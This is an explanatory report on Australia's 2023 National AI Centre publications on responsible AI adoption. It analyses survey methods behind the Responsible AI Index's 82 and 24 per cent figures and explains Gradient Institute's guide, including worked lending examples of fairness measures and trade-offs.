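# CSIRO and National AI Centre reports of 2023 on responsible AI adoption in Australia

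## The National AI Centre, the eight ethics principles and the reports of 2023

In 2023 Australia's National AI Centre published a survey of how businesses were using artificial intelligence, a guide to using it responsibly, and a count of the country's AI companies. The centre is a government-funded body that promotes AI adoption by Australian business. The Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency, coordinated it at the time. Responsible AI means developing and using AI to meet both ethical and business aims, with someone accountable for its effects. The guide concerned eight ethics principles that the Australian Government released in 2019. CSIRO promoted the guide in *New report to help business implement responsible AI* (2023), citing a survey finding that 82 per cent of businesses believed they were practising AI responsibly,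 but less than 24 per cent had measures in place to make sure of it.

### The centre and its partners

The government announced the centre in May 2021 and explained it a month later in the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources' *Australia's AI Action Plan* (2021), a $124.1 million strategy (all sums are in Australian dollars). The centre would be part of Data61, CSIRO's data and digital arm, and would coordinate the country's AI expertise and help small and medium-sized firms overcome obstacles to adopting AI. Four "capability centres", each with a speciality such as robotics, would offer those firms advice and training. The reasons were largely economic. The department cited an estimate that digital technologies, including AI, could add as much as $315 billion to the economy by 2028. It also regarded public distrust as a major barrier to adoption, which is why the industry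 strategy covered ethics.

The national centre's share of the money is hard to establish. According to SmartCompany's *Federal budget unpacks details of the government’s $124 million AI spend*, the budget provided $53.8 million over four years for the national centre and the four capability centres together. iTnews' *Four industry-run AI centres to share in $44m* reported that the capability centres were to share $44 million of federal money. If both sums came from the same allocation, about $10 million would remain for the national centre. Brookes, in *Google made founding partner of CSIRO’s National AI Centre*, put CSIRO's funding at nearly $45 million, but this also covered a scholarship programme for AI graduates.

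Melissa Price, then minister for science and technology in the government that had planned the centre, launched it in December 2021. CSIRO (2021) named Stela Solar, a director of AI solutions at Microsoft, as the centre's head, and she started in January 2022. CSIRO's *FAQ* lists the centre's three initial themes as "AI at Scale" (moving firms from pilot projects to full production), responsible AI, and diversity and inclusion.

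Foundation partners are outside organisations that "collaborate and co-invest" with the National AI Centre, according to CSIRO's *Partner with the National AI Centre*. Google became the first in 2022. Melanie Silva, its managing director for Australia and New Zealand, said that Google's engineers and researchers would work with the CSIRO team to bring AI to industry, Brookes reported. The other foundation partner was CEDA, the Committee for Economic Development of Australia, a membership-based think tank founded in 1960. It had more than 620 members, including businesses, government departments and universities, at the time of its *AI Principles to Practice* (2022).

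So a company that sells AI and a think tank with many business members had a share in a body whose purpose was to spread AI. This does not make the centre's figures wrong, but the centre wanted adoption to grow and presented responsibility as a way to achieve that. When the guide came out, Solar said businesses had told the centre that their ability to innovate with AI was closely linked to their ability to earn trust.

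### The eight principles

The AI Ethics Principles are part of an AI Ethics Framework for businesses and governments that design, develop or use AI. They are voluntary and supplement existing law. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) summarises all eight, and the table condenses those summaries.

| Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | AI systems should benefit people, society and the environment. |
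| Human-centred values | They should respect human rights, diversity and individual autonomy. |
| Fairness | They should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly. |
| Privacy protection and security | They should uphold privacy rights and keep data secure. |
| Reliability and safety | They should work dependably for their intended purpose. |
| Transparency and explainability | People should be able to find out when AI is dealing with them or significantly affecting them, and what it is doing and why. |
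| Contestability | Where a system significantly affects someone, there should be a timely way to challenge its use or output. |
| Accountability | The people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable and answerable for its outcomes, and human oversight should be possible. |

A developer trying to follow these principles soon needs more guidance than they provide, most clearly on fairness. The fairness principle rules out unfair discrimination without specifying which differences in treatment are unfair. Suppose a bank uses AI to approve loans, and 80 of 100 applicants from one district would repay, compared with 50 of 100 from another. Even a system that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 80 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second. To approve 65 per cent of each group, the bank would have to reject 15 people who would have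 repaid and lend to 15 who would not. People who think fairness means treating all reliable borrowers alike will prefer the unequal approval rates, while those who think it means giving both districts credit at the same rate will prefer the equal ones. The principle's wording is compatible with either view, and better engineering cannot decide between them.

When the guide came out, Bill Simpson-Young, chief executive of Gradient Institute, the Australian non-profit research institute that wrote it, told CSIRO that what counts as fair depends on the nature and size of a system's harms and benefits. He said the system owner (the person who sets an AI system's objectives and answers for whether it meets them) has to work this out with the people affected and with legal and subject experts. The other principles leave gaps too. The one on reliability gives no acceptable error rate, and the one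 calling for timely challenges sets no number of days. Gradient Institute's *New guidance to help businesses implement responsible AI* describes such high-level statements as important for setting an organisation's intent but "often not directly helpful" to the people who build or oversee systems.

### What earlier studies had found

The government first trialled the principles in a pilot with six companies: Commonwealth Bank, National Australia Bank, Insurance Australia Group, Telstra, Microsoft and Flamingo AI. CEDA later summarised the difficulties. Companies had to make sure that AI products they bought from others were responsible, and they had to educate their staff. They were also unsure how to assess and keep measuring principles that involve value judgements, such as fairness.

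For a CSIRO study, Sanderson and colleagues interviewed 21 of the agency's scientists and engineers who worked with AI. The interviews took place between February and April 2021 and had a median length of 37 minutes. The researchers found the first participants through a call across the organisation and the rest through recommendations, and stopped when interviews no longer added new perspectives. Each participant chose the three or four principles most relevant to their work and described how these principles came up, how they dealt with them, and what tools or processes would help. The researchers then sorted the transcripts by principle, and three reviewers independently checked the result.

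The interviews showed that the principles pull against each other in practice:

- Privacy against accuracy. Methods that protect sensitive training data can make the resulting model less useful, and participants commonly had to manage this trade-off.
- Explainability against accuracy. One participant described choosing a model with slightly lower performance because the reasoning behind its predictions was easier to convey.
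- Explainability against privacy. A highly explainable system may be more open to privacy risks.
- Openness against commercial value. Releasing source code makes a system more transparent, but it costs money to prepare and maintain, and it usually lowers what the software is worth.

Participants also disagreed about who should be responsible for a system's effects. Some held developers and users equally responsible, while others thought developers could not be responsible for uses they did not control. Participants took contestability to mean that a user can overrule the system's recommendation. This is narrower than the principle, which is meant for anyone the system significantly affects, including people who never use it. They also noted that fairness has several definitions and measures, and that choosing between them is partly a question of values.

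Sanderson and colleagues concluded that such choices should not fall to designers and developers alone. They recommended, among other things, mapping the principles to a range of practices, with design notes for developers, which is close to what the guide later offered businesses. The study is good evidence of the kinds of conflict that arise, but not of how common they are. All 21 participants worked for one research agency, and twelve led teams or groups. The researchers, themselves from CSIRO, relied on what participants told them and did not inspect any systems. They acknowledged that the choice of interviewees may have limited the range of views.

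In late 2021 and early 2022, CEDA held workshops that shifted the focus from research staff to organisations at large. These were roundtables with CEDA members that included discussion, written comments and polls. Google and IBM supported the work, and two people from Gradient Institute were among those who gave the introductory talks. In the best-known result, 88 per cent of participants expected trust and consumer confidence in AI to be a high or very high priority for their organisation in future, while 12 per cent said it already was. The 12 per cent figure is more informative, because respondents can name a future priority without committing to anything.

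In the discussions behind the polls, participants reported that technology and data teams were largely or solely responsible for governing AI, the arrangement that Sanderson and colleagues had warned against. A third thought that business leaders in their organisation misunderstood responsible AI practices, and a quarter thought the same of their risk and compliance teams. Several said that data and privacy training was compulsory for all employees, while training on AI compliance was voluntary or only for technical staff. Participants found high-level principles easy to agree on but hard to apply to daily business decisions. Among other things, they wanted guidance from regulators and experts on how to consider fairness.

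CEDA acknowledged that the workshops were not a representative sample of Australian business, and that attendees probably came from organisations more engaged with the subject than most. If so, the average organisation was doing worse than those represented. CEDA also noted that the problems were broadly the same as those in the government's pilot. After about two years, the published principles had apparently done little to reduce them.

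The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) examined AI from the perspective of company boards in *The State of AI Governance in Australia*, launched on 31 May 2023, three weeks before the guide. According to AAP's *AI use not the Wild West, company executives warned*, the researchers compiled the study in December 2022 from surveys, interviews and workshops with more than 300 people, including company directors. The institute's main finding, reported in UTS's *Corporate leaders take note* (2023), was that organisations were routinely deploying AI without clear strategies or adequate safeguards. About two-thirds of Australian organisations were already using AI or actively planning to. The material dates from the weeks after ChatGPT's release, so it can reflect little of the workplace use of chatbots that followed.

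The principles are voluntary, but UTS researcher Lauren Solomon, one of the lead authors, told AAP that AI systems already fall under privacy, consumer protection, anti-discrimination, negligence, cyber security and workplace safety obligations, as well as laws for particular industries. A company may ignore the fairness principle without penalty, but it is still liable if its system discriminates unlawfully.

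### The three reports

| Date | Report | Author | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *Australia's AI ecosystem momentum* (the Momentum report) | National AI Centre, from surveys by Forrester Consulting | To describe business use of AI and the obstacles to it |
| June 2023 | *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (the guide) | Gradient Institute, for the centre | To offer businesses practical steps for applying the eight principles |
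| December 2023 | *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem: Catalysing an AI industry* | Four CSIRO researchers, for the centre | To describe Australia's AI companies and research for investors, policymakers and others |

The December report, *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Hajkowicz, Bratanova and colleagues, 2023), is about the country's AI industry and research rather than ethics. The researchers searched two commercial company databases and the centre's own lists, found 1,606 candidates, and screened them down to 544 companies whose main business was making and selling AI products and services. They left out overseas technology corporations with offices in Australia because they could not separate those firms' Australian activity from the rest. Australia produced 1.6 per cent of the world's research publications on AI, compared with 1.2 per cent of publications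 on all subjects, but only 0.2 per cent of AI patent applications had an Australian inventor. The researchers also interviewed 28 people from companies, universities and government agencies. In the interviews, responsible AI came up mainly as a commercial opportunity, on the argument that buyers trust the "Australian brand".

In a June 2025 update, *Australia’s artificial intelligence ecosystem*, Bratanova, Hajkowicz and colleagues (2025) identified 1,533 AI companies. The trade publication IDM, in *Melbourne Beats Sydney as Australia's AI Capital*, reported that the number had nearly tripled since 2023 but acknowledged that better data explained part of the rise. The 2023 count included only companies that sold AI as their main business, while the 2025 count also included companies that were actively adopting it. The researchers also searched with 337 terms, up from 105, and used job advertisements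 to find firms that the earlier method had missed. Bratanova and colleagues warned that these changes limit direct comparison. The number of listed companies, for example, rose from 13 to 412, and most of those use AI without developing it. Of the 1,121 private companies in the new sample, only 110 had started in 2023 or 2024.

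## What the surveys measured, and what the 82 and 24 per cent figures mean

The National AI Centre's 2023 reports for business relied on two surveys from late 2022. For the Momentum report, Forrester Consulting asked organisations how they bought and used AI. For the Responsible AI Index, the source of the 82 and 24 per cent figures, the research firm Fifth Quadrant asked organisations how responsibly they thought they were using it. In both surveys, managers answered for their own organisations. Fifth Quadrant finished its survey three weeks before ChatGPT was released, and Forrester's data are also dated November 2022, so the answers describe how businesses used AI before chatbots became common office tools.

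### The Momentum report

CSIRO's *Australia’s AI ecosystem momentum* (2023) combines two online surveys with four interviews. One survey covered 100 buyers, meaning IT and business managers with a say in their organisation's AI strategy. The other covered 100 people at suppliers of AI products or services. Forrester also interviewed two buyers, in healthcare and retail, and two suppliers.

The main finding was that AI projects usually involve several outside firms. Buyers reported an average of four providers per project. Only 17 per cent used a single provider, and 28 per cent used more than six. Suppliers reported an average of three partners on customer projects, which makes four firms when the supplier itself is counted. This is a simpler explanation for the lower number than CSIRO's suggestion that it might reflect a misunderstanding of how much work a project takes.

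Buyers who had adopted AI estimated that it saved an average of 30 per cent of the time spent on existing processes and added $361,315 in revenue per AI initiative. The leading barriers were new security threats and poor data quality, at 59 per cent each. Buyers had most trouble finding AI training (61 per cent), AI-specific data management (60 per cent) and AI governance (59 per cent), meaning the rules and oversight an organisation applies to its AI. Only 19 per cent had their governance skills entirely in house, while 41 per cent got them from service providers and 34 per cent combined the two.

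Some of these figures changed meaning when they were reported elsewhere. CSIRO's press release, *New report from National AI Centre explores AI adoption by businesses* (2023), described buyers and suppliers together as a group of 200. SmartCompany (2023) then reported that organisations with a single provider made up 17 per cent of "the 200 businesses surveyed". The figure describes buyers only, so it represents at most 17 organisations, not 34.

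A group of 100 is also small. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error around 17 per cent is about seven percentage points either way, so the true share could plausibly be from 10 to 24 per cent. Near 60 per cent the margin is almost ten points, which is too wide to rank the three scarce capabilities reliably. CSIRO did not explain how Forrester recruited its respondents, and a sample that is not random can be wrong by more than these margins. The government had created the centre partly to help small and medium-sized firms, but no buyer came from an organisation with fewer than 50 employees, and 68 per cent came from organisations with 500 or more.

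The revenue figure, an average of $361,315 per initiative, is the least reliable. Only 70 of the 100 buyers had implemented AI (44 had no plans to expand it, 24 were expanding it and two were cutting back), so the average comes from at most 70 people's estimates. CSIRO published no median, range or number of answers, and one large claim can dominate such an average. If 69 organisations had each gained $100,000 per initiative and one had gained $18.4 million, the average would be almost exactly the published figure. Respondents also had to separate the revenue that AI brought in from revenue they would have earned anyway, and CSIRO did not explain how they did so. Even if the figure is accurate, it is only about a tenth of one per cent of annual revenue for a firm with sales of $350 million, which is near the middle of the sample.

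The text of the Momentum report does not always match its data. The summary calls a clear return on investment the most important quality buyers look for in a provider, at 51 per cent, but six other qualities score higher in the chart. The text also describes most suppliers as industry networks and academic bodies, but each of those categories accounts for 10 per cent in the appendix.

Knowledge of responsible and trustworthy AI practices was one of the six qualities that outscored return on investment. It scored 53 per cent, but its lead is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. The survey has little else on the subject. The last of the report's five closing messages covers responsible AI, largely as software to buy, such as tools that explain how a model reached its output. The report supports this message with a 2020 Forrester publication, not the new survey.

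When the guide came out in June, Solar cited the Momentum report as evidence that trust, privacy, security, data quality and skills were the top obstacles to AI projects (CSIRO, 2023). The report names the last four as obstacles but has no finding on trust as a barrier. CSIRO's announcement cited the Responsible AI Index for evidence on responsible practice.

### The Responsible AI Index in 2021 and 2022

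Gradient Institute launched the first edition of the Responsible AI Index in 2021 with Ethical AI Advisory, a firm led by Catriona Wallace. Telstra and the insurer IAG sponsored it. IAG reported an average score of 62 out of 100 across 416 organisations, with 8 per cent in the top band, called "Maturing". According to Gradient Institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched*, only 32 per cent believed they were capable of implementing responsible AI.

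For the *Responsible AI Index 2022*, Fifth Quadrant surveyed an online panel of business people between 24 October and 9 November, using a ten-minute questionnaire. The 439 respondents all had significant influence over AI strategy in organisations with at least 20 employees that were using AI or planned to within a year. The results exclude the smallest firms and every firm with no interest in AI, so they do not describe Australian business as a whole. About a third of the organisations surveyed had not yet started using AI.

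Respondents rated their organisation from 0 to 10 on 16 statements, such as having a leadership team that is clearly accountable for the impact of AI systems. These ratings make up three quarters of the organisation's score, and the rest is a count of how many of 13 listed actions it had taken. Fifth Quadrant describes the count as a correction for respondents who overrate themselves, but at a quarter of the total it cannot correct much. An organisation that rated itself 8 on every statement and had taken none of the actions would score 60, only 2.5 points below one that rated itself 5 throughout and had taken all 13.

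The average score barely moved, from 61.6 in 2021 to 62.1 in 2022, but every one of the 13 actions became less common.

| Action | 2021 (%) | 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed global best practices and frameworks | 30 | 24 |
| Engaged leadership teams on responsible AI | 28 | 23 |
| Reviewed AI vendors' systems and processes | 31 | 25 |
| Evaluated risks and opportunities for human rights | 29 | 22 |
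| Developed materials to aid decision-making | 27 | 26 |
| Reviewed underlying databases for potential bias | 30 | 23 |
| Hired technical consultants or professionals | 34 | 24 |
| Consulted specialists in ethical AI | 33 | 24 |
| Hired a more diverse workforce | 24 | 18 |
| Hired non-technical consultants or professionals | 23 | 16 |
| Reviewed AI algorithms for potential bias | 31 | 26 |
| Monitored outcomes for customers or employees | 30 | 25 |
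| Sourced legal advice on potential liability | 25 | 23 |

These shares add up to an average of about 3.8 reported actions per organisation in 2021 and 3.0 in 2022. If Fifth Quadrant scored both years in the same way, that fall alone would have lowered the average score by about 1.5 points. The score rose by half a point, so higher self-ratings would have had to add about two points. Over the same period, awareness of the government's eight ethics principles rose from 57 to 70 per cent.

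The fall in actions does not prove that businesses became less careful. Any single change of less than about six points could be due to chance. The question also asked what an organisation had done, and a firm that reviewed its databases in 2021 could not have undone the review by 2022. Part of the fall must therefore come from differences between the two groups of respondents, or from people answering only about recent activity. The sample also appears unstable, since scores rose six points in a year for organisations with 20 to 99 employees but fell for all three larger size groups.

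The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Launch of the Responsible AI Index Report by the Gradient Institute* (2023), a brief to the minister, describes the index as a way to measure the success of government policies. The brief's summary of the findings includes the flat score and the growing awareness of the principles, but omits the fall in all 13 actions.

### Where 82 and 24 per cent come from

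Each figure draws on answers to several questions. Fifth Quadrant asked respondents whether they agreed with eight favourable statements about their organisation's AI, one for each ethics principle, and matched each statement with one action. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Maturity Index 2022 Executive Summary* gives the results, and the table condenses the wording.

| Principle | Statement | Agreed (%) | Matching action | Had done it (%) |
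|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Our AI's benefits to people, society and the environment outweigh its costs | 81 | Assessed risks and opportunities for human rights | 22 |
| Human-centred values | Our AI is human-centred at its core | 77 | Reviewed databases for bias | 23 |
| Fairness | We have robust processes to minimise unfair treatment | 79 | Reviewed algorithms for bias | 26 |
| Privacy and security | Our AI complies with privacy and security regulations | 84 | Hired technical consultants or professionals | 24 |
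| Reliability and safety | We design our AI to be safe and not to harm or deceive | 84 | Monitored outcomes for customers or employees | 25 |
| Transparency | We can show and explain how algorithms work | 84 | Developed materials explaining AI inputs and decisions | 26 |
| Contestability | We have a timely process for people to challenge our AI | 80 | Set up recourse mechanisms | 23 |
| Accountability | Our leadership can be held accountable for our AI's impact | 85 | Engaged business leadership on responsible AI | 23 |

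The 82 per cent figure is the average of the eight levels of agreement, which add up to 654 and average 81.75 before rounding. The eight action figures add up to 192 and average exactly 24 per cent. The difference is the 58-point "action gap" that Fifth Quadrant publicised. Fifth Quadrant's infographic *The Responsible AI Index* gives the average agreement as 84 per cent next to the same 58-point gap. The 84 must be a misprint, because 84 minus 24 is 60.

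The 82 per cent figure is the average level of agreement across eight statements, and the 24 per cent figure is the average share of organisations that had taken each of eight actions. These averages do not show how many respondents agreed with all eight statements, or how many organisations had taken none of the actions.

The meaning of the two figures changed in stages. Announcing the index in May 2023, Fifth Quadrant (2023) wrote that "on average" 82 per cent of respondents believed they were taking a best-practice approach, while only 24 per cent were taking deliberate action. Later in the announcement, it wrote "most businesses (82%)", without "on average". Seven weeks later, CSIRO changed the second figure to "less than 24 per cent" of businesses with "actual measures in place". Gradient Institute, which had supported the index, used nearly the same words, and the trade press repeated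 them.

CSIRO's version cannot be right. Since 26 per cent of organisations had reviewed their algorithms for bias, the share with at least one measure must be at least that high, and was probably much higher. In answer to another question, 59 per cent said they had formal AI standards or guidelines in every business function that used AI, and a further 31 per cent had them in some functions.

Fifth Quadrant asked only the organisations already using AI about a separate list of 15 practices, and their answers confirm the error. These organisations had adopted 3.6 practices on average, and a third had carried out risk assessments. If only 24 per cent of them had any measures, each of those would have needed all 15 practices to bring the average to 3.6, but even the more mature organisations averaged 4.3. Most AI users had probably adopted a few of the practices, with very few adopting most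 of the list.

The organisations that publicised the gap had a stake in it. IAG, which sponsored both editions, founded and sponsors Gradient Institute, and the 2022 index materials recommend a forthcoming guide from the institute and the National AI Centre. A large gap between belief and action supported the case for such a guide. There is no sign that anyone altered the data, but those involved had little reason to question the most striking interpretation.

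### How much of the gap is real

Even with the correct description, the 58-point gap is too large. Much of it comes from counting mild agreement as belief. On average, only 31 per cent of respondents strongly agreed with each statement, and using that figure reduces the gap to about seven points. People also tend to agree with flattering statements in surveys, particularly about work they are in charge of. A list of specific actions requires them to remember whether each one happened, and they may forget some in a ten-minute questionnaire.

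Several of the pairs also match poorly, so a low figure for the action does little to disprove the statement. An organisation can comply with privacy law without hiring technical consultants, for instance by relying on its own staff. Reviewing databases for bias is one way to look for discrimination, but it has little to do with whether a system is "human-centred at its core", a phrase respondents could interpret as they liked. Leaders can be accountable for an AI system even if nobody has briefed them on responsible AI, though they may be badly prepared.

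The contestability pair is much closer in meaning, since a timely process for challenging an AI system's decisions is nearly the same thing as a recourse mechanism for people it harms. Yet 80 per cent claimed the process and 23 per cent had set up the mechanism. Some of the difference comes from organisations that had no AI in use and so nothing to challenge. Even if all of these, about 34 per cent of the sample, agreed with the statement, the other 46 points of agreement must have come from AI users, who made up about 66 per cent of the sample. That means at least roughly 70 per cent of AI users claimed to have a process, while only 28 per cent reported a recourse mechanism, a gap of at least about 40 points.

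Different readings of the word "challenge" may explain part of that. Some managers may have taken it to mean a user overruling the system, as the CSIRO scientists interviewed in 2021 did. If so, they were not necessarily overstating what they had in place, but a customer turned down by their system would still have had no clear way to object.

There is a similar gap for fairness. While 79 per cent of respondents claimed robust processes to minimise unfair treatment, 26 per cent had reviewed their algorithms for bias and 23 per cent had reviewed their databases. At most 49 per cent had done either, assuming none had done both, so at least 30 per cent claimed robust processes without reporting a review of either. Some may have used other safeguards, such as human review of each decision, but they would have had difficulty knowing whether those safeguards worked without examining the system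 or its data.

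## How the guide turns eight principles into 26 practices

*Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (Reid, O'Callaghan and Lu, 2023) offers advice and a catalogue of tools to managers like those in the index who said they had fair processes but had not reviewed the system or its data. All three writers worked at Gradient Institute. They did not survey businesses and report no tests of the tools they list. Fifth Quadrant, the firm behind the index, helped them design the summary graphics.

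For each principle, the guide gives three or four practices, which are activities that help put the principle into effect. It explains how each practice serves the principle, who should carry it out and when, what kinds of tools exist, how some popular ones differ, and where the tools fall short. It describes the selection as pragmatic and incomplete, and does not explain why some practices were included and others left out. Many of its 188 references lead to products from Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google. Google was a foundation partner of the National AI Centre.

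One typical practice is eliciting potential impacts. Before anyone designs the system, its owner brings together legal experts, specialists in the field and representatives of the people it would affect. The owner tells them exactly what the system might do, and they list as many harms and benefits as they can, to be ranked later. The suggested tools include the Ethics Canvas (a free workshop template) and the ethical matrix (a table that matches affected groups with the issues that concern them).

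### Who carries out the practices

Reid and colleagues assign each practice to one or more of three roles. Senior directors (D in the table) set strategy, policy and incentives but do not make decisions about individual systems. System owners (O) are in charge of a particular system, and the development team (T), which may include outside suppliers, designs and builds it.

| Principle | Practices and roles |
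|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | Elicit potential impacts (O, T); assess impacts (O, T); set ethical objectives (O, T) |
| Human-centred values | Design for human autonomy (T); achieve outcomes ethically (O); incorporate diversity (D, O, T) |
| Fairness | Contextualise fairness (D, O); measure fairness (O, T); mitigate unfair impacts (O, T) |
| Privacy protection and security | Consult privacy and security experts (D, O); guard against attacks (T); minimise the collection of personal information (O, T); consider privacy-preserving models (T) |
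| Reliability and safety | Curate datasets (O, T); conduct pilot studies (O, T); monitor and evaluate continuously (O, T) |
| Transparency and explainability | Make appropriate disclosures (O); enable external scrutiny (O, T); offer appropriate explanations (T) |
| Contestability | Understand obligations (D, O); establish human review of contested decisions (O); support affected individuals (D, O, T) |
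| Accountability | Raise awareness of responsible AI (D, O, T); establish roles and responsibilities (D, O, T); conduct independent external audits (D, O, T); create positive incentives (D) |

System owners have a part in 21 of the 26 practices, the development team in 19 and senior directors in nine. Of the five practices that don't involve owners, four belong to developers alone and one, creating incentives, belongs to directors. The owner's part is larger than these figures show, because offering explanations is labelled as a practice for developers only, yet they produce the explanations to the owner's specifications.

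The guide is less consistent about timing. It says impact assessment should start before development and continue after launch, for instance, but does not link incentives or expert advice on privacy to any stage of a system's life.

### Models, systems and bought-in AI

The owner has a large share of the work because the guide distinguishes between an AI model and an AI system. A model produces predictions, recommendations or content. A system includes the model, the actions available and the process for choosing among them, which may involve people. In the guide's example, a model predicts how well an offer would persuade a customer, while the system chooses the offers and sends them by text message. The prediction affects no one until the system acts on it. A bank could therefore change who gets a loan without changing its credit model, by moving the score an applicant needs.

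Reid and colleagues expected many readers to buy AI from vendors, and they warn that buyers are still responsible for how a system operates. A buyer should know about the system's algorithms, data and objectives, and ideally help to specify them. Otherwise the buyer may be accountable for risks it cannot control. A buyer also has fewer ways to correct unfair results, because the vendor has usually already chosen the design and training data. It may still be able to adjust the final decisions if the model supplies confidence scores.

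The warning is sound, but the guide does little to help buyers act on it. None of the 26 practices is about procurement, although CEDA reported that companies in the government's earlier pilot had named the ethics of purchased products as a difficulty. A large bank may be able to demand details of a vendor's training data, but a small retailer probably cannot, and the guide has no sample contract terms or list of questions for it to use.

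The guide treats accountability as a relationship between an accountable party, which must have a clear scope of responsibility, and a forum, the person or body it answers to. The forum must have the right to ask the party to explain and justify its decisions, and the party must be able to do so. The forum may also have the power to impose penalties or corrections. In a bank, for example, the owner of a lending system might have to explain the system's results to the board, which could order changes.

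This account draws partly on *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021), which shows why naming a responsible person is not enough. It describes a poorly trained personnel officer who ranks job applicants with software that is unsuitable for some of the posts. Her managers encourage her to use the software for everything. She can give honest but bad reasons for a decision, and blaming her leaves out the managers who set the conditions. Loi and Spielkamp also argue that an agency is answerable only in form if people can demand answers from it but not from the company that built its software. A business that cannot find out how its purchased system works is in a similar position with its customers.

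### Two measures of fairness in lending

The guide's three fairness practices are to decide what fairness means for a particular system, measure it, and reduce any unfairness. For example, a hypothetical bank might have 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 60 creditworthy applicants in group A and 40 in group B. Its system approves 90 per cent of the creditworthy applicants and 10 per cent of the rest in both groups.

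| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 |
| Other applicants approved | 4 of 40 | 6 of 60 |
| Total approved | 58 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

The system satisfies equalised odds, which requires the same error rates in every group. A creditworthy applicant has a 90 per cent chance of approval in either group, and any other applicant has a 10 per cent chance. The system fails demographic parity, which requires the same approval rate in every group, because the two groups' approval rates differ by 16 percentage points.

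As with the two districts in the earlier loan example, the conflict arises because the groups differ in the share of applicants who would repay. If p is the creditworthy share of a group, the approval rate is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p, so a group with a higher p has a higher approval rate. With equal error rates, the approval rates can match only if p is the same in both groups or the system approves creditworthy applicants at the same rate as others, which would make it useless.

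To choose a measure, the bank has to judge where the difference between 60 and 40 comes from. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of a user guide that Reid and colleagues recommend, describes demographic parity as suitable when the data are biased, or when they are accurate but describe an unjust situation. Equalised odds is more suitable when the recorded outcomes are reliable and both kinds of error matter about equally. A lender's records may not be reliable, because the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

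Some tools lead the user through a series of questions to a recommended fairness measure. Reid and colleagues advise caution with these, because different concerns can lead to different answers. The Fairness Compass, for example, recommends demographic parity whenever reliable outcome data are missing, because the available data support no other measure. It does so even if the owner does not define fairness as equal approval rates.

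They also reject the common safeguard of hiding a characteristic such as gender from the model. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who proposed equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, explain that other data often reveal the hidden characteristic. The bank also needs to know each applicant's group to measure fairness, and collecting that information creates privacy and legal risks.

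Hardt and colleagues estimated what different rules would cost a hypothetical lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. A single cutoff for all racial groups kept 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit, equalised odds kept 80.2 per cent and demographic parity kept 69.8 per cent. Equalised odds was expensive because the scores predicted default less accurately for some groups, and the rule forces the lender to classify every group as poorly as the one that is hardest to predict. The invented bank avoids this cost because its model is equally accurate for both groups. Although the percentages are calculated rather than taken from a real bank, they show that the choice of measure can affect profit as well as fairness.

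### Putting a limit or a price on unfairness

Suppose the bank's owner wants to narrow the gap in approval rates. Each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default costs $1,500. The developers keep the model and offer three sets of cutoffs.

| Option | Approved in A (defaults) | Approved in B (defaults) | Gap in points | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 58 (4) | 42 (6) | 16 | $75,000 |
| Compromise | 54 (3) | 46 (8) | 8 | $72,500 |
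| Equal | 50 (3) | 50 (11) | 0 | $65,000 |

Reid and colleagues describe two methods, one of which is to turn fairness into a constraint and then maximise profit. If the owner allows a gap of up to 10 points, the bank chooses the compromise. The constraint guarantees a minimum standard but doesn't reward doing better. If another set of cutoffs halved the remaining gap to 4 points and cost only $100 in profit, the bank would still choose the compromise.

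The other method, called scalarisation, assigns a monetary cost to unfairness and subtracts it from profit. Here, each percentage point of the gap adds a set amount to that cost.

| Price per point | Current | Compromise | Equal | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $71,800 | $70,900 | $65,000 | Current |
| $500 | $67,000 | $68,500 | $65,000 | Compromise |
| $1,000 | $59,000 | $64,500 | $65,000 | Equal |

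The ranking depends entirely on the price, which the bank cannot determine from its data. Reid and colleagues note that setting the price is often at least as hard as choosing between the options directly. They add that a price can oversimplify what the owner wants. If the compromise earned $69,000 instead of $72,500, for example, it would not rank first at any price, but an owner looking at the three options might still prefer it. The current cutoffs would beat it at any price below $750 a point, and the equal cutoffs would beat it at any price above $500.

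Equal approval rates also have drawbacks that the price doesn't include. Defaults in group B rise from 6 to 11, and Reid and colleagues warn that lending more freely to a disadvantaged group can harm its members in the long run if many cannot repay. The error rates are also no longer equal, since the bank now approves 78 per cent of creditworthy applicants in A and 98 per cent in B. Using a different cutoff for each group resembles positive discrimination, which the guide describes as controversial in some settings, so the bank would need legal advice.

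The guide gives this choice to the system owner because it is an ethical judgement. Developers can work out what each option would do, and they have to explain the results to the owner, but their technical expertise does not qualify them to decide how much profit the bank should give up to narrow the gap. The owner has authority over the system's objectives and has to justify them to the organisation.

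An owner whose bonus depends on profit may still prefer the current cutoffs. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend making the same person responsible for both business and ethical objectives and counting both in performance reviews. This works only if the ethical objectives affect the bonus substantially. If the bonus fell slightly when the gap widened but rose sharply with profit, the owner's incentive would barely change.

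Owners may also find it hard to know their own preferences. Their choice can depend on the order in which they see the options, and a loss in performance may matter more to them than an equal gain. Gradient Institute's *AI Impact Control Panel* is software meant to help by repeatedly prompting decision-makers to say what results they would accept and which objectives matter most to them. Gradient Institute says there is no objectively correct way to balance the objectives.

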